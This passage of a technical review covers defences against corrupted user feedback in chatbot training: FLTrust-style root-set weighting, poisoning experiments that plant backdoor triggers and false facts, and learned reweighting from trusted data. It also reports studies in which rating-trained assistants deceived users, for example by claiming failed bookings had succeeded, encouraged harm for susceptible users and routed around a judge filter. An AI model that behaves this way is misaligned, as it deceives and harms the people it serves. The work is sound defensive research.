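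The next table shows the share of test examples that the model got wrong, taking the worst of these four attacks for each method.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Krum | Coordinate-wise median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar data | 4% | 16% | 90% | 13% | 4% |
| MNIST, differing data | 4% | 28% | 91% | 90% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 90% | 90% | 27% | 14% |
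| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 90% | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| Phone motion | 3% | 32% | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Tissue images | 10% | 64% | 95% | 47% | 13% |

Krum and the median failed on several datasets even though 80% of the contributors were honest. FLTrust's error was never more than four percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack. On all but the simplest dataset, it withstood the adaptive attack until attackers made up roughly 40% to 60% of contributors.

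The contributors' updates also improved the model. On MNIST, when contributors held differing data, a model trained on the 100 root examples alone had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust without an attack and 6% under the worst attack. The 100 examples were therefore too few to train a good model but enough to identify useful updates.

Cao and colleagues also tested variants of the method. When they let negative cosines count, the error rose to 28% without an attack and about 90% with one. The trusted data worked better for judging contributors than as another contribution to the average. When they added the server's own update with a trust score of 1, the adaptive attack raised the error to 94%.

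### Testing each update on held-out examples

Zeno, a 2019 method by Cong Xie, Sanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta, scores each update by how much it would lower the loss on a few held-out examples, minus a penalty for the update's length. The server then averages the updates with the highest scores. Like FLTrust, Zeno doesn't need an honest majority, but at least some contributors must be honest.

A small update lowers the held-out loss roughly in proportion to its dot product with the direction that lowers that loss fastest. FLTrust's cosine is the same dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Zeno and FLTrust therefore measure nearly the same thing, and differ mainly in how they treat length and whether they drop low-scoring updates or reduce their weight.

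*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes related methods. Loss-based rejection compares the loss with and without each update and removes updates that raise it. Cao and colleagues note that earlier tests often found this ineffective. Sageflow instead weights each update by its loss on a small dataset held by the server. A held-out loss measures only damage on the held-out examples, so an update that changes behaviour on one rare topic can pass.

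### Weighting whole sources

The server can also compare contributors' data with trusted data directly. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) treats each contributor as a source with its own dataset. It defines a source's discrepancy, d, as the largest gap, across all models under consideration, between a model's average loss on that source and its average loss on a small trusted reference set. A source with flipped labels has a large discrepancy, because a model that does well on the reference set does badly on the source.

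If source i has r_i examples and weight w_i, the method chooses weights that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ w_i d_i + τ √(Σ w_i² / r_i).

The first term penalises weight on sources that differ from the reference set. The second term measures noise and is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to the amount of data it supplies. The developer chooses τ by testing on the reference set. A very large τ gives the same weights as pooling all the data, and a τ near zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the reference set.

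The minimum is reached when each source's weight is proportional to r_i × (cutoff − d_i), with no weight for sources whose d_i exceeds the cutoff. This is similar to the rule of Chaudhuri and colleagues, in which weight falls linearly as the corruption rate rises, except that here the developer measures each source's quality instead of needing to know it in advance.

Konstantinov and Lampert's method beat both pooling all the data and training on the reference set alone for every type and amount of corruption they tested. It makes no assumption about how many sources are corrupt.

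*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies learning without a reference set, where the learner knows only which source each example came from. If a fraction *a* of the sources is manipulated and the learner merges all the data, then on some problems its error exceeds *a*/(8(1 − *a*)) with probability at least 1/20, even though a perfect rule exists. At *a* = 0.2, this threshold is about 3%, and more data doesn't lower it.

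Keeping the sources separate removes this limit if fewer than half are manipulated. The learner keeps every source whose data resembles that of at least half of the others, and trains on those. Each kept source must resemble at least one honest source, so it can't do much harm. With k honest sources of r examples each, the error above the best achievable level is of order

1/√(kr) + a/√r,

ignoring logarithms. It falls to zero as r grows, but adding more sources shrinks only the first term. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this entirely, because some error of at least order a/r remains however many sources there are.

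A chatbot's developer should therefore record who left each rating. But in the running case, 100,000 users might leave only ten ratings each. If 20% of the users are hostile, the term a/√r is about 0.06, ignoring constants. Reducing it to 0.006 would take 1,000 ratings per user. Merging users into larger groups raises r, but a single attacker then makes the whole group count as manipulated.

### Attacks and defences since 2025

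Independent tests support the early results for FLTrust when the root data is representative. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. Under attacks on the updates themselves, FLTrust had the highest average accuracy, at 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.5% and 68.8% for the coordinate-wise median and 62.4% and 57.2% for plain averaging. The server's root data had the same distribution as the contributors' data, which favours FLTrust.

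Researchers have tested many published defences under easier conditions. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found that about 30% used only MNIST, a dataset on which models are hard to damage, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a chatbot that keeps training. They started from a network that already recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy, and had ten contributors fine-tune its final layer for 50 rounds. The root dataset had 1,000 examples. Attackers could change their data but had to train on it normally.

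In one attack, hostile contributors added a small white pattern to a fifth of their sketches and labelled those sketches as donuts. They were trying to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that would make the model classify any sketch with the pattern as a donut. The next table shows how often the attack worked.

| Hostile contributors | Plain average | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
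| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust never excluded anyone. Most of the attackers' sketches were correctly labeled, so their updates still pointed partly in the right direction and received positive trust scores. When half of the contributors were hostile, FLTrust cut the attackers' share of the weight from 50% to 27%. The backdoor was still growing slowly, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds, so results after 50 rounds may understate the danger to a model that trains indefinitely. Accuracy on ordinary sketches hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only overall quality would have missed the attack.

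Even honest contributors had trust scores of only about 0.4. The score is the cosine between a contributor's update and the server's, so at 0.4, 84% of the contributor's update, measured by squared length, is perpendicular to the server's. The root data gives no information about whether that part of the update is good.

The other main weakness is a mismatch between the root data and the contributors' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing more of the root dataset from a single class. On CIFAR-10, the error under the adaptive attack was 20% with balanced root data, 27% when one class made up 40% of it, and 68% when one class made up 60%. At 80%, the model failed even without an attack. *XFED* (2026) reports that accuracy also falls and vulnerability rises on shopping data as the root data becomes more lopsided. *FoggyTrust* (2026) points out that FLTrust can give too little weight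 to honest contributors whose data differs from the root data, and proposes using several root datasets.

Root-set methods are therefore still among the best defences against attackers who try to wreck a model, if the trusted data is representative. They are weaker against attackers who hide a small harmful change in otherwise useful updates. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) notes that researchers still don't fully understand cosine-based defences and lack proofs under weaker assumptions.

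### Users as contributors

To apply FLTrust to user feedback, the developer would treat each user as a contributor and the overseer's thousand judgments as the root dataset. The developer holds all the ratings, so it can compute each user's update itself, perhaps for only the final layer of the reward model. A hostile user then can't send an arbitrary update like (−60, 80) and can only choose what to rate and how. This limit rules out the crudest attacks but not the kind that Perifanis and Pavlidis tested.

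FLTrust increases the influence one person can gain by opening many accounts, because it rescales every update to the same length, so an account with one rating can count as much as an account with a hundred. Suppose 90,000 honest users leave ten ratings each, and an attacker leaves one rating from each of 100,000 accounts. The attacker supplies a tenth of the ratings but controls 53% of the accounts. The developer can instead weight each account by its number of ratings, up to a cap. Below the cap, an attacker then gains no extra weight by splitting ratings among more accounts.

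Another defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to contributors whose updates resemble one another over many rounds, but honest users who agree also send similar updates. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FoolsGold averaged only 49.9% accuracy on MNIST under data poisoning, compared with 89.6% for plain averaging. Other work, such as *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026), avoids the problem by assuming that the server has authenticated every contributor's identity.

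Most users also leave too few ratings for a reliable score. Suppose the random part of each rating's update is about 30 times as long as the part that honest ratings share, and is spread evenly over 100 parameters. With 1,000 trusted judgments, about a quarter of honest users with ten ratings each would have a negative cosine and lose all their weight, while half of the users who rate at random would have a positive cosine. With 1,000 ratings per user, almost no honest user would have a negative cosine.

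The developer can collect ratings from each user over many weeks before scoring that user. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) builds up contributors' reputations over many rounds, and reached 67.3% accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, compared with 58.4% for Krum. But a user who leaves ten ratings a week would take almost two years to reach 1,000, and the early ratings would be of models the developer had since replaced. Some later methods avoid scoring users by learning a weight for each example.

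A root dataset of a thousand judgments will cover some topics badly, and attackers can target those topics. Perifanis and Pavlidis had 100 root examples for each of ten kinds of sketch, but a chatbot's users ask about far more than ten topics. When attackers in their experiment relabeled circles as donuts, three who held 64% of the circles did more damage under plain averaging than five who held 21%. The overseer can reduce the problem by drawing replies at random from current conversations and adding extra ones on high-risk topics. Comparing users with trusted judgments on the same topic would be fairer, but splitting a thousand judgments across twenty topics would leave only fifty for each, the size of the smallest root dataset that Cao and colleagues tried.

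Honest minorities can lose influence for the same reason. If the overseer's judgments come mostly from conversations in English, users who write in another language may have low trust scores because they rate different kinds of replies. Krum and the medians would also tend to ignore them, because they are few. *FL-OA* (2026) notes that when root data differs from contributors' data, the server's update diverges even from benign updates, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. The developer can have the overseer check a random sample of ratings from low-scoring users, and should add those ratings to the root dataset if they are sound. This restores the group's weight without giving attackers a guaranteed minimum weight. If the users simply have different tastes, no choice of weights will let a single shared model satisfy everyone.

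Scoring users doesn't remove a bias that nearly all of them share. Suppose every user rewards both accuracy and flattery. Their updates point partly in the overseer's direction, so they all get similar positive trust scores, and the weighted average contains about as much flattery as an unweighted one. FLTrust likewise gave almost no protection in the sketch experiment when all ten contributors were hostile. For a shared bias, the developer would do better to subtract the measured gap between users and the overseer.

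## Experiments: how user feedback alone can change a language model

Discounting hostile users is useful only if their feedback could otherwise do harm, so a developer needs to know how much of it a language model can be trained on safely. Researchers have measured this by adding known numbers of false ratings to ordinary training data. They have found no single safe value for the corruption rate λ, because the number of false ratings needed to change a model depends on the training method, the attacker's goal, and whether honest users rate replies to the same questions.

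### What one user can do with ratings

An ordinary user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the reply, so the user can't directly insert a false statement into the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* tests how much protection this gives. The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The training method was KTO. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, and a public preference dataset took the place of honest users.

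To find an upper limit, the researchers first gave the attacker privileged access and put false replies directly into the training data. The trained model picked the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. This shows how much preference training can change what a model states as fact, but the figures don't apply to an attacker who can only use the chat window.

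The next table gives the results for an ordinary user, as the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim.

| Attacker's aim | Choice between two answers | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack (5% before) | no effect at usual doses |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | no effect at usual doses |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

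A model guessing between two answers would pick the false one half the time, so the 51% for invented facts means the model had become undecided about claims it had rejected 95% of the time before training. The result for false news is stronger, but the untrained model was already wrong roughly a third of the time.

The attack mostly failed on open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them from the attacker, the model went back to its original answers about invented facts and news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack did work for insecure code, with only 200 poisoned examples. The model could already produce the insecure pattern, which skips a standard security check when a program connects to a website, so the ratings only had to make that pattern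 more likely. *LLM Hypnosis* suggests that this is easier than replacing existing knowledge with something new.

Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, barely changed in any of these experiments. General benchmarks would therefore not have revealed the attack, as in the sketch experiment.

The effect was much smaller with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies instead of single ratings. The attack reached 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports similarly weak results for an attack with privileged access to the data. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's reply on about 99% of the poisoned training pairs but produced the attacker's behaviour on only 30% and 7% of new prompts. A model can learn to rank a bad reply above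 a good one and still seldom write it, because DPO rewards increasing the bad reply's probability relative to the good one's, even if the bad reply remains unlikely.

### Whether the count or the share matters

For several years, the usual estimate was that an attacker had to poison about 5% of the preference data. That estimate comes from work on annotators, who have more control than users because they write their own prompts and choose between two replies. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a hostile annotator who wanted a secret trigger word to unlock harmful replies. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on a dataset of about 42,500 comparisons.

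The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, reduced its accuracy at scoring the safer reply higher from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the assistant trained against that reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, stayed safe until about 5% of the comparisons, or 2,100, were poisoned. Rewarding harmful replies has little effect if the assistant hardly ever writes one.

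A 3% share was enough when the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic, or when the developer ran PPO over the data twice. Rando and Tramèr inferred that the share mattered more than the count, because two passes at 3% exposed the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5% but had a weaker effect. This evidence is thin because repeating examples isn't the same as adding new ones. They also kept the dataset at one size, so the count and the share otherwise rose together. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) covered 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They repeated the 5% estimate as a sign that preference training is relatively robust, but also noted a 2024 attack that needed only 1%.

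To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while varying the amount of clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* for pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

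The same held for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. However, Souly and colleagues didn't test preference training. Unlike a rating, a poisoned document or example reply lets an attacker control the text that the model imitates.

*LLM Hypnosis* provides the missing test for ratings. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, which supports the count explanation, but only for two-choice questions on one subject and for shares down to about 1%. In the running case, 100 false ratings would be one in 10,000, a share a hundred times smaller, and nobody has shown that the effect survives that much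 dilution in preference training.

Later work suggests that 5% is not a general threshold. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned supervised fine-tuning and then preference training in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. As in the study by Rando and Tramèr, the attacker wanted a trigger that would make the model give harmful replies. The next table compares how much data was poisoned at each stage.

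| Training stage | Source | Dose and result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Souly and colleagues | 250 documents worked, 100 failed |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Sanderson and colleagues | 2% of the refusal examples (90) worked |
| Reward model alone | Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% (about 212) sharply cut accuracy |
| Reward model, then PPO | Rando and Tramèr | about 5% (2,100) worked |
| Reward model, then PPO | Sanderson and colleagues | 5% failed |
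| DPO | Sanderson and colleagues | 2% worked every time, less fell short |
| KTO, ordinary user | *LLM Hypnosis* | 1% (100) worked on two-choice questions |

The attackers had different goals, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the training method clearly matters. Attacks succeeded against DPO on its own at 2%, while PPO resisted them at 5%. Training directly on ratings probably gives a developer less protection than first fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

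That protection can fail if an attacker has also poisoned an earlier stage of training. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning data, clean preference training reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. When they poisoned the preference data as well, the backdoor came back. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and at most 1% of the comparisons raised the success rate to nearly 100%. With PPO, neither attack achieved much alone, but the combination worked, probably because the poisoned fine-tuning made the assistant write some harmful replies that the corrupted reward model could then reinforce.

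In a model trained every week, a week of clean feedback may therefore hide an earlier attack's effects without removing them. Sanderson and colleagues tested successive stages of one training run, not successive weeks of user feedback, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### When honest feedback dilutes an attack

A few bad ratings among a million good ones barely change an overall average, which is the usual argument for relying on volume. They are diluted much less on a single question, because a rating mainly affects replies to similar prompts. *LLM Hypnosis* proposes that the number of poisoned examples matters for this reason, because they all push the model the same way, while ordinary feedback on other subjects pushes it in unrelated directions and cancels little of their effect.

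Suppose a thousand of the week's million ratings concern one company, and an attacker adds 500 false ones about it. That makes λ 0.05% across all ratings, but one third among ratings about the company. The theory of corrupted data still applies, but the developer has to use the second figure to judge the risk to answers about that company. On a subject that no honest user asks about, such as an invented animal, λ is close to 100% however many people use the assistant.

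More honest feedback on the same subject should help against a false claim, because it contradicts the claim directly. It can't contradict a backdoor in the same way, because honest users don't type the trigger and so never rate the model's responses to it.

Extra clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a model told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the same user name. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists with other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the original name, and never without it. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect,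 and training on twenty times as many produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can't learn which of them goes with the unusual behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger remove this ambiguity, and the model learns to associate the behaviour with the trigger. They saw a weaker version of the same pattern with harmful behaviour. When they mixed examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria with clean answers, the rate of misaligned replies under the cheating instructions rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

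The effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that resembles them. Clean data on unrelated tasks didn't produce it. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and nobody has repeated them with user ratings. They do show that a developer can't establish that a batch of feedback is harmless by training a model on that batch by itself, because it may have a different effect when mixed with the rest of the training data.

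Theoretical work is somewhat reassuring. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which shows that an attacker who can only add comparisons to a fixed dataset may need many of them to mislead the training. The experiments above mostly targeted a single fact, coding habit or trigger, and an attacker who wanted to change a model's behaviour in general might well need far more feedback.

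A real product would also be harder to attack than these laboratory models. Companies can filter suspicious prompts, limit how much feedback one account contributes and remove duplicates, and *LLM Hypnosis* tested none of these measures. Rando and Tramèr likewise assumed that nobody checked the labels. On the other hand, real users might share the false belief and so make the attacker's task easier, which the simulated honest users never did. The models were small by current standards, but Rando and Tramèr found the same 5% threshold at 7 and 13 billion parameters, so size gave no protection within that range.

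Above all, these developers had no trusted signal. They trained on honest and hostile feedback together and weighted every example equally, so the results apply to a system with no overseer. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that this kind of training still has few defences against attacks aimed at a chosen behaviour, and proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels.

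### Users who reward harmful replies

A model can learn harmful behaviour from ratings even without an attacker, if some users sincerely approve of replies that hurt them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the assistant and other language models as the users. In each round, the simulated users rated conversations, and the researchers trained the assistant on those with especially high or low ratings, then used the updated assistant in the next round.

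The researchers chose four settings in which they expected harmful behavior. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant encouraged drug use and violence when a user wanted approval for them, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, played down the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

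In one experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% couldn't correct this with their ratings, because they never saw the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor triggered by the user's personality.

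Such a problem would barely show up in an overall measure of bias. In the running case, a random sample of a thousand checked replies would include about twenty replies to the susceptible users. If the users had approved all twenty and the overseer rejected them, the measured gap between users and overseer would grow by two percentage points. That is only slightly more than the gap's standard error, which is about 1.6 points if users and the overseer also disagree at random on a quarter of replies. An overseer who read the individual disagreements would be more likely to notice that the twenty replies had something in common.

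Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed close to those of the original model, and the differences vanished when only 2% of users were susceptible.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed public safety data into every round, using it for up to 75% of the training examples. At 75%, if all examples have equal weight, the weight on user feedback, w, is 0.25. The added data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The safety data came from other conversations and didn't cover the situations in which users were rewarding harm. A low w is therefore not enough if the trusted examples miss those situations.

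The second remedy was a veto, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation and the researchers removed the ones it judged harmful from training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking at all, which the judge was less likely to flag. A filter removes the faults that the judge can recognise, and training then favours whatever else earns a high rating.

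No real users took part, and the researchers describe the feedback in one setting, advice about harmful choices, as unrealistic. But real logs contain similar ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives an example of a user praising a harmful reply, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds favourable ratings for conversations that could undermine users' independence.

Later experiments have produced more mixed results. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. For each model, the researchers measured how much more harmfully it treated those users than the others. They then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size, which is 1 if the gap always grows with size and −1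 if it always shrinks.

In the therapy-like setting, the correlation between model size and harm was −0.84, so larger models tended to do less harm. They tended to do more harm when giving advice about harmful choices (+0.81) and answering political questions (+0.72). The assistant's assigned role partly explained the difference, since telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm in the advice setting. Larger models were also better at detecting a wish for approval from a user's writing style, and they exploited it. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful, and several models that later diverged showed no gap before training.

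Safety training gave some protection. In the therapy-like setting, two models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of their own size showed little harm. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection partly to their training method, GRPO, which compares five replies to the same prompt. A harmful reply that the model almost never writes is unlikely to be among them, so training rarely reinforces it. Williams and colleagues instead picked the ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated conversations out of 160, which gave a rare harmful reply a good chance of entering the training data.

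Live ratings are more like the second method, because users usually rate one reply to each prompt. A developer can still compare several replies by training a reward model to predict the ratings, but the assistant may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about a production chatbot, describes this problem. The chatbot's developers decided not to train directly on predicted thumbs-ups, and used the predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies.

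## Experiments: learning the weights from a small trusted set

A developer with some trusted judgments can learn a separate weight for each piece of user feedback, choosing the weights that make the trained model agree best with the overseer. The attack experiments instead gave all feedback equal weight. Learned weights clearly improved reward models in tests, even when the feedback included votes from bots, but the tests didn't include an attacker who knows the method and adapts to it.

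### Choosing weights by their results

The method solves one problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training. Given weights w₁ to w_m for the m pieces of user feedback, the developer finds the model parameters θ that minimise

w₁ × loss₁(θ) + … + w_m × loss_m(θ).

The result depends on the weights, so call it θ(w). The outer problem is to choose weights, none of them negative, that minimise

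the average loss of θ(w) on the n trusted examples.

In this pure form the model never trains on the trusted examples, which affect it only through the weights.

Trying every combination of weights is impossible, so the developer starts with all weights at 1 and improves them step by step. Each step uses the metagradient, which measures how much the trusted loss would change if the developer raised one example's weight slightly and trained again. The update is

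new w_i = w_i − (step size) × (metagradient of example i),

with any negative result set to zero.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, its predicted approval for replies that correct a user's mistake. One user gave such a reply a thumbs-up (1), and another gave one a thumbs-down (0). With squared error and equal weights, training sets the prediction to their average, 0.5. The overseer has approved a third reply of this kind, so the trusted loss is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Raising the weight of the thumbs-up would reduce this loss by moving the prediction towards 1, so its metagradient is negative, at −0.25. The metagradient of the thumbs-down is +0.25. With a step size of 1, the weights become 1.25 and 0.75, the prediction rises to 0.625 and the trusted loss falls to 0.14. Further steps would push the weight of the thumbs-down to zero.

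A neural network connects the examples through many parameters instead of one. For a single small training step, an example's metagradient is minus the step size times the dot product of the example's gradient and the gradient of the trusted loss. An example therefore gains weight if it moves the model in a direction that reduces the trusted loss. FLTrust measures nearly the same thing for whole contributors.

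Mengye Ren and colleagues used this one-step version in 2018. Meta-Weight-Net (2019) trains a small network that turns an example's loss into a weight. Gold Loss Correction (2018) uses trusted examples to estimate how often each true label is replaced by each wrong one, then adjusts the loss accordingly instead of weighting examples.

An example's effect after a single training step can poorly predict its effect on the finished model. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead compute the metagradient through longer stretches, typically 5% to 10% of a training run. They update the weights after each stretch and restart from the original model once a run is complete. Very short stretches made the results significantly worse, which they suggest may explain some earlier disappointing results with reweighting.

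### Correcting a bias that most users share

Scoring whole users can't remove a taste for flattery that nearly all of them have. Weighting single examples can, at least in principle. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what the weights would have to be. For any pair of replies, training on weighted votes gives the same result as training on clean votes if

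(weight of votes for the first reply) / (weight of votes for the second) = (clean odds) / (observed odds).

Suppose users prefer a flattering reply to a plain one 80% of the time, and the overseer would prefer it only 20% of the time. The users' odds are 4 to 1 and the overseer's are 1 to 4, so a vote for flattery should count one sixteenth as much as a vote against it. If 99% of users preferred flattery, a vote for it should count only 1/396 as much. The model would then depend heavily on the few users who dissented, and no weights would work if nobody did.

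Qu and colleagues prove that solving the two-level problem yields these weights under ideal conditions. Every kind of comparison must have some chance of entering the trusted set, and the weights must be free to differ between any two kinds. In practice, a developer has to learn from a limited number of trusted examples which votes reflect flattery.

### A test on 155,577 votes

Driss and colleagues, some of whom work at Arena, used votes from its site, Chatbot Arena. Their main training set contained 155,577 votes, each a choice between two replies to the same prompt. They also had 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity.

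Two smaller datasets stood in for trusted oversight. The "expert" set came from Arena votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts, with 3,000 examples for learning the weights and 547 for testing. The "STEM" set covered mathematics, science and coding, with 6,796 examples each for learning and testing. Its labels came from qualified annotators or checks of mathematical correctness, so it is closer to a trusted signal than the expert set, whose labels are still visitors' votes. Another 100 examples were used to decide when to stop training. Most of the reward models had half a billion parameters.

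On the STEM test set, the model trained with learned weights had a loss of 0.578. The best rival method, TRAK, which estimates how much each vote helps on the target examples and keeps only the highest-scoring votes, had a loss of 0.619. Learned weights cut the loss by 15% compared with equal weights, so the loss with equal weights was about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of a model that gives both replies the same score.

 

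The model with learned weights typically assigned the correct choice a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for TRAK and 51% for equal weights. With equal weights, the model therefore learned almost nothing about expert judgments from a large volume of public votes, and reweighting the same votes helped modestly.

Keeping or discarding whole votes was risky. TRAK did best when it kept 90% of the votes. When it kept only the top 10%, its loss rose to 1.02, far worse than guessing, and the loss for another selection method, TracIn, reached 1.74. In 81% of the votes that TracIn kept, the visitor had chosen the shorter reply, compared with 40% of all votes. The reward model may have learned to favour short replies, though Driss and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this caused the failure.

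Learned weights also helped with cheap labels from another AI model. Gemini 3 Flash judged the same pairs of replies and agreed with the visitors 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human votes produced a worse model than the human votes alone when the weights were equal, but the best model of all when the weights were learned.

The outer problem can use any differentiable measure of the finished model as its trusted signal, not only comparisons. In one test, the goal was to reproduce Arena's ranking of language models. Training directly on a measure of rank agreement gave a correlation of only 0.33 with the true order. Ordinary training on votes gave 0.54, and weighting the votes to improve rank agreement raised this to 0.63. An overseer who can judge a model's overall performance, but can't label many individual replies, could use the method the same way.

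The main drawback is the amount of computation required. In one test with 77,000 votes, the method took 58 GPU-hours to reach a better trade-off between cost and loss than competing methods. A developer who ships a new version every few hours couldn't easily learn new weights for each one.

### Votes from bots

To test the method on hostile data, Driss and colleagues mixed the 10,000 flagged examples with between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary votes. If every flagged example counts as corrupt, the corruption rate λ ranged from 9% to 50%. With the expert set as the target, the flagged examples could harm an unweighted model, especially when they made up a large share of the data. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases. The weights of the flagged examples drifted downwards, although the method had no information about which examples Arena had flagged.

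This is the most direct evidence that a small trusted set can protect a reward model from real abuse. But the abuse came from bots that Arena had already caught, and they weren't trying to get past learned weights. The test also measured average loss on expert prompts, not whether an attacker had planted a false claim or a backdoor.

### Training on the trusted examples instead

An alternative to learning weights from the trusted examples is to train on them directly. Driss and colleagues compared three ways of using a fixed number of STEM examples alongside 33,000 ordinary votes: adding all of them to the training data, using all of them to learn weights, or using 250 to learn weights and adding the rest to the training data. The third method gave the lowest test loss for every number of STEM examples they tried, from about 1,700 to 6,796.

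A few hundred trusted judgments may therefore be enough to guide the weights, and the overseer in the running case could provide that many. However, the comparison favored the learned weights, because the baseline added 1,700 trusted examples to 33,000 votes and weighted them all equally, so the trusted data made up only about 5% of the training objective. A stronger baseline would give the trusted examples more weight, in line with the closed-form formula for the best weight.

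Another alternative to learning weights is to train on the users' votes first and then fine-tune on the trusted examples. Driss and colleagues compare the two in theory, using a linear regression with two useful features and a very large number of weak, irrelevant ones. Half of the users' labels are correct, and the other half have a systematic bias of size δ. An ideal method that searches every subset of a fixed size, smaller than half of the data, can find one that is almost free of the bias. With at least four trusted examples, the method's error shrinks to zero as the user data grows. Fine-tuning can't remove all of the bias, because there are too few trusted examples to correct every direction in which the model could be wrong.

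The proven advantage may be small. In the version they use for their main statement, the error left after fine-tuning is at least

δ² / (2π(1 + n)²).

With four trusted examples, this lower bound on the gap is 0.6% of δ², and with a thousand it is less than a millionth of δ². The true gap could be larger. The ideal method is also far too slow to run, and the theorem doesn't show that metagradients find the same subset. When all labels are correct and the trusted examples resemble the user data, choosing a subset provably has no advantage over training on everything and then fine-tuning.

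### Weighting new feedback

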